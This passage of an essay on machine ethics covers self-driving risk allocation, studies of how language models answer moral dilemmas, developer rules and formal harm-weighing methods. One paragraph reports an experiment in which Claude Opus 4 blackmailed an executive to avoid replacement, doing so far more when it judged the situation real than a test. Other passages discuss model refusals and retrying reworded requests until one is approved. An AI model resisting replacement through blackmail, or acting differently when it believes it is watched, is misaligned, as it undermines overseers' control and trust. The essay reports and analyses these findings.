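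They might reply that pedestrians gain from self-driving cars in other ways. Researchers at the American driverless taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. If the new cars cut a pedestrian's ordinary risk from 40 in a million to 15, he would be safer than he is today even with the extra 10 from swerving. This is a good reason to allow the cars, but it doesn't justify the swerving, because he would be safer still if they drove just as well and stayed off the pavement.

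Dramatic choices of this kind are rare, and much of the recent work is about ordinary driving. A car that keeps further from a lorry on its left may have to pass closer to a cyclist on its right. In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published software that plans a car's path by estimating the risk to everyone nearby. It considers the total risk, gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, and limits the risk that anyone may face. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. The limit prevents the software from putting too much risk on the cyclist to reduce the total, but the engineers still had to choose the weights, and the cyclist has no way of knowing them.

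## General-purpose AI models asked to sacrifice some for others

The engineers in Munich had to write down how much each principle counts. Nobody does this for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text and then from people's ratings of its answers. The council could describe its plan to the model in ordinary words and ask whether to go ahead. Even the developers cannot look up how the model weighs 2,000 detainees against 30 lives, so researchers give models dilemmas and count the answers.

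### How models answer

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, and to 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined than people to do nothing when a larger benefit conflicted with a moral rule.

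A second study suggests that this may reflect a bias towards answering "no" rather than respect for rights. The researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant holding back. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, while the people did not. Such a model might tell a council "no" when asked whether to detain the 2,000, and "no" again when asked whether to leave them free. The researchers concluded that these biases probably come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

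*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared how six models responded to moral dilemmas alone and when discussing them in pairs or threes. In cases where someone must directly harm one person to save many, the groups tended to rate the harm as more acceptable. The average shift was more than seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though several models did not follow the overall pattern. On a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, the groups also gave more impartial answers, favouring whatever helps the most people regardless of who they are. A council that asked three copies of a model to debate its plan as an extra safeguard might therefore get a more permissive answer than it would from one copy.

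Researchers have also given models the imaginary crashes that Rahwan and his colleagues put to the public. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models come close to the average human preference but exaggerate it. If 60 people in 100 would spare the younger victim, a model might do so almost every time, leaving the other 40 with almost no influence. The models' answers also match human opinion much better when the question is asked in some languages than in others.

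*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in early tests, models frequently refused to discuss the crash dilemmas at all. Researchers have to get past these refusals to have answers to count, so their results may not describe what an ordinary customer would see.

The description of a case also affects models' decisions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models' decisions matched people's quick, intuitive votes on a set of dilemmas between 62 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a statement of the consequences changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision in 16 of 100 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 12 of 98. In the city, the council would describe the consequences.

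None of these experiments compares a victim who agrees to a sacrifice with one who refuses. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) comes closest, but it asked models to rate a victim's moral character, not to decide whether to sacrifice anyone. None of the models gave a victim a lower rating because of prior consent. They declined to answer more often when the victim had not consented, perhaps because they treat harm without consent as worse, or only because such stories trigger their safety training. A more direct test could give models the ambush with a volunteer and again with a conscript, and compare their verdicts.

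### Answers and conduct

A model's opinion about a dilemma is weak evidence of what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses wrongdoing by a person they may be close to, and separates three easily confused questions: what would be right, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would decide. Even the third answer only shows how the model responds to a story.

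People's replies to such stories are not very reliable either. In 2018 psychologists in Belgium told volunteers that five caged mice were about to get a painful electric shock, unless the volunteer pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. Of the people facing the cages, 84 per cent pressed it. Only 66 per cent of those who merely read about the situation said they would, and people's answers to trolley problems did not predict who pressed. (The researchers did not really shock any mice.)

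Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The experiment did not involve a sacrifice for the greater good. But if models behave better when they appear to recognise a test, their answers to trolley problems, which are especially easy to recognise as tests, are poor evidence of how they would act in a real case.

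A deployed model might never be given the whole dilemma. One copy could sort the addresses in the neighbourhood, another could draft the detention order and a third could book the vans, without anyone asking any of them whether the detention was right.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, mostly relies on the models' judgement in its January 2026 version. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the people at risk have consented. Because consent is one of several considerations, a large enough benefit could presumably outweigh its absence.

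The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude must not break any of them, even when an argument for doing so seems compelling. The prohibitions restrict what Claude does and do not require it to stop others from doing the same. They are therefore constraints in Nozick's sense, and a model in the sheriff's position could not break one to prevent ten other violations.

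OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, reached a similar result by a different rule. It prohibited models from pursuing goals of their own beyond their instructions, and gave vigilantism as an example. A model that followed this rule would not sacrifice anyone for the greater good on its own initiative. The Model Spec also prohibited helping anyone with persecution or mass surveillance. The council would probably deny that detaining a neighbourhood was persecution, and the model would have to assess that claim.

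### Summing harm, with a penalty for singling people out

Researchers have also tried to build moral principles into a machine's calculations directly. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2026), in *Quantifying Harm*, start with a definition of harm to one person. It compares what happened with a *default*, the level of welfare that the person could normally expect:

harm = (the lower of the default and the alternative) − what actually happened

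If the result is negative, the harm is zero. Suppose a waiter can normally expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill, but a diner with only $5 in cash leaves $1. She harms him by $4 rather than $19, because she could not have left more than $5. If she had $30 and left $20, she would not harm him, although he would have been better off with $30.

To judge a policy, a machine adds up everyone's expected harm. It then adds a fixed penalty, *α*, if the policy singles out any group on a list drawn up in advance. A policy singles out a group if its members' average harm exceeds the population's average by more than *β*. A listed group can be an ethnic minority, the residents along the route of a new motorway, or a single person.

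Suppose the city sets β at a tenth of a year and α at 300 years, and the default for every resident is to live out a normal life in freedom.

| Who the police detain | Sum of harms | Average harm in the listed group | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,200 years | None singled out | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 drawn from all residents | 1,000 years | None singled out | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 drawn from a known minority of 10,000 | 1,000 years | 0.1 of a year | 0 | 1,000 |
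| One neighbourhood of 2,000 | 1,000 years | Half a year | 300 | 1,300 |

The machine would allow the lottery and forbid emptying the neighbourhood. Simply adding up the losses would not separate the two cases. But the machine would also allow the police to draw everyone from the known minority. Members of that minority lose a tenth of a year on average, which raises the average loss for the whole city slightly above zero, and the difference between the two averages is just below the limit, β. Officials who know the limit can spread a burden across a minority until the difference falls below it.

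The protection can also disappear when it is most needed. Suppose the attackers are threatening one religious congregation of 2,000 people, and all 30 victims would come from it. If the congregation is on the list, doing nothing also incurs the penalty, because its members would lose an average of 0.6 of a year each. The two penalties cancel out, and the machine empties the neighbourhood because a loss of 1,000 years is smaller than a loss of 1,200. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that their method goes back to plain summing when every option harms a listed group.

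The choice of default matters even more. In the paper's version of the surgeon's case, the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health. Taking the healthy man's organs then harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody, so the machine leaves him alone. In the city, if the default for the 30 is whatever would happen without the measure, doing nothing harms nobody, and the machine would reject every kind of detention. If their default is a normal life, it would approve the lottery. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the council and its opponents now disagree about which default to use.

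The formula does not include consent, so a volunteer's half-year in a cell counts as much as a conscript's unless a designer lowers the volunteer's default to account for consent.

The method can also adjust probabilities to match how people react to risk, which gives a new answer to Norcross's argument about headaches. People who drive to fetch headache pills have learned from experience that the risk is negligible, so they treat one in a million as zero. When they read about a poisonous gas that carries the same risk, they exaggerate the risk. Beckers and colleagues conclude that Norcross's comparisons involve two different risks and do not form a cycle.

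That may explain people's reactions, but it would be dangerous for a machine to copy. In another of their examples, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that chance. Most people still prefer the faster car. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill 500 more people, and a machine that treated small risks as zero would count none of those deaths.

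### Comparing objections one at a time

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) propose a procedure, based on Scanlon's contractualist theory, that a machine would use to make moral decisions without adding up harms. For each person an action affects, the machine records how much the action matters to that person with respect to each value on a list, such as privacy. It drops anything below a set limit. Each remaining entry becomes an argument for or against the action on behalf of one person, and a stronger argument defeats a weaker one regardless of how many people are on each side.

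In one example, a household robot has to decide whether to tell a man that his partner has secretly smoked a cigarette. Her privacy has a weight of 3, and his interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. The robot keeps quiet, and would do so even if ten relatives each had an interest of weight 2 in knowing. If she had agreed to the disclosure, her objection would no longer count and the robot would tell him.

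In the city, the procedure lets the police detain all 2,000 people, as other kinds of pairwise comparison do, because a death outweighs each detainee's loss of half a year. A detainee who agreed would withdraw her objection, but if she refuses, a stronger objection still outweighs hers. The procedure therefore lets consent permit a harm without letting refusal forbid it. A designer could add a rule against detaining anyone who has not consented and is not liable, but that rule would be a constraint rather than a result of comparing objections.

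That result assumes that an unknown victim's argument counts as much as a death. If the machine counts each resident's argument only as a 30-in-a-million risk, the detainees win, as the residents of the chosen neighbourhood do under Frick's theory. If two arguments have equal weight, they defeat each other and the machine produces no verdict.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. In practice, designers would usually set the weights or infer them from the situation. If people could set their own, they could exaggerate their objections to get their way. The machine cannot account for a value that is missing from its list. It also evaluates one action at a time, so it might approve twenty small burdens on the same neighbourhood, although the residents could reasonably reject the whole series.

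Whichever method a machine uses, somebody has to tell it who is affected and how. According to *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a complete calculation would need to include every being that matters morally, how each one affects the others, and all the later consequences of each possible action. No real machine can do this, so it has to choose how many people to distinguish and how far ahead to look, and computation spent on one leaves less for the other. If it saves computation by treating the city as a single unit, it cannot detect that the burden falls on 2,000 people. If it looks only six months ahead, to the day the detainees come home, it misses the jobs and homes they have lost.

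### Stricter rules for machines than for people

Even if a model were as good as an experienced official at judging when a sacrifice is justified, there would be reason to give it less freedom. The officials of a thousand councils will make different mistakes, but if all the councils use the same model, a flaw in its reasoning can affect every city that faces a similar case.

The model also depends on what people tell it. A council that wants approval can enter 60 deaths instead of 30, and a model without other sources cannot check the figure. People can also reword a refused request and try again. If a model wrongly approves an unjustified sacrifice once in a hundred attempts, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one approval. An official would become suspicious long before that, but a model may have no record of the earlier attempts.

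Better models with access to reliable evidence could reduce these problems, but they would still lack a mandate. Nobody elected them, and the people harmed by their mistakes cannot hold them to account in the way that residents can vote out a councillor or a detainee can sue the city.

However, a machine that refuses to harm anyone can also let more people die. Beckers and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients, and a treatment that cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. A machine that must never cause a death would withhold the treatment, so 500 of every 1,000 patients would die instead of 200. The preference for inaction that Cheung and her colleagues found could have similar results if doctors relied on a model's advice. A model used everywhere would repeat mistaken refusals as widely as mistaken approvals.

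This is a good argument against a ban on causing harm, but a weaker one against a ban on harming people without their consent. A doctor can ask the patients, and most would presumably accept the treatment, since it cuts their risk of dying from 50 to 20 per cent. A machine that needed their consent could still treat those who accepted. Requiring consent leads to more deaths when the people at risk refuse or cannot answer, or when a few would have to suffer to save others. In the city, it would lead to 30 more deaths if the council's forecast is right.

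That drawback is smaller if the model only has to leave the decision to someone else. A model forbidden to order a detention could still estimate its effects, identify who would bear them, and pass the question to officials who answer to voters. The resulting delay matters little for a plan to detain people for six months, but much more for a car whose brakes have failed, so people have to settle the car's rule in advance.

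Kanwal and colleagues suggest a more fundamental objection to strict rules. They treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for minds with limited time and information, and think it would be a mistake to make machines copy human limits. A machine with much greater capacity might therefore no longer need a simple rule against sacrificing people. But they judge each strategy by how closely it approximates an ideal calculation of total welfare over time. Someone who thinks a detainee's right is more than a shortcut to the best total has no reason to expect greater computing power to remove it. Even with a more accurate forecast of how many lives it could save, the council would still lack the detainees' consent.

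### "Some bad things happening"

Before any model can make such a decision, people have to decide to deploy it, often at the risk of others who had no say. On 4 October 2026, Politico published an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first edition of its newsletter and podcast *Decoded*. When Brendan Bordelon asked how OpenAI differed from its rival Anthropic, Altman answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology," as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026).

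Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he excluded "the really catastrophic risks" from this and supported tougher regulation in some areas. But he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI, and valued their freedom to use it. According to Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, he would not accept restricted access in exchange for a promise of no major hacks, misuse or scams.

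Altman's position almost reverses Walzer's. Walzer forbids sacrificing innocent people unless a catastrophe is imminent, while Altman would accept ordinary harms for a larger benefit as long as the harms do not become catastrophic. He makes the same kind of argument as the council, but without its figures. Common Dreams quotes a pollster, Adam Carlson, who complained that Altman had not specified which bad things he meant. Unless the harms are specified, nobody can check whether the benefits outweigh them.

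The reply that attracted the most attention came from the technology company Proton. Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* quotes its summary of Altman's view, that he is happy to accept bad things "As long as they happen to you." This is a little unfair, because many victims of AI also benefit from it, and Altman runs some of the risks himself. But the burdens and benefits can still fall on different people. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot may lose her savings to an AI-written scam and get nothing in return, unlike an office worker who falls for the same scam but uses a chatbot every day. Altman's appeal to people's freedom to use AI does not help the pensioner, because the scammer chose to use it and she did not consent to the result.

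Altman can answer that restricting access also has victims. Someone may die of an illness that a chatbot would have recognised, and that patient never agreed to the restriction either. This is a serious answer, and the council makes the same argument on behalf of the 30. But a company that earns money from wider access has a reason to overestimate how many lives that access will save. Officials who do not expect to be detained have a similar reason to play down the harm of detention.

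In the same interview, Altman said it would be "completely unacceptable" for one San Francisco laboratory to control AI and decide how to distribute its benefits, Free Press Journal reports. Illinois governor JB Pritzker made a similar complaint about the harms, replying that Altman should not decide for humanity which bad things it has to accept, according to Cybernews.
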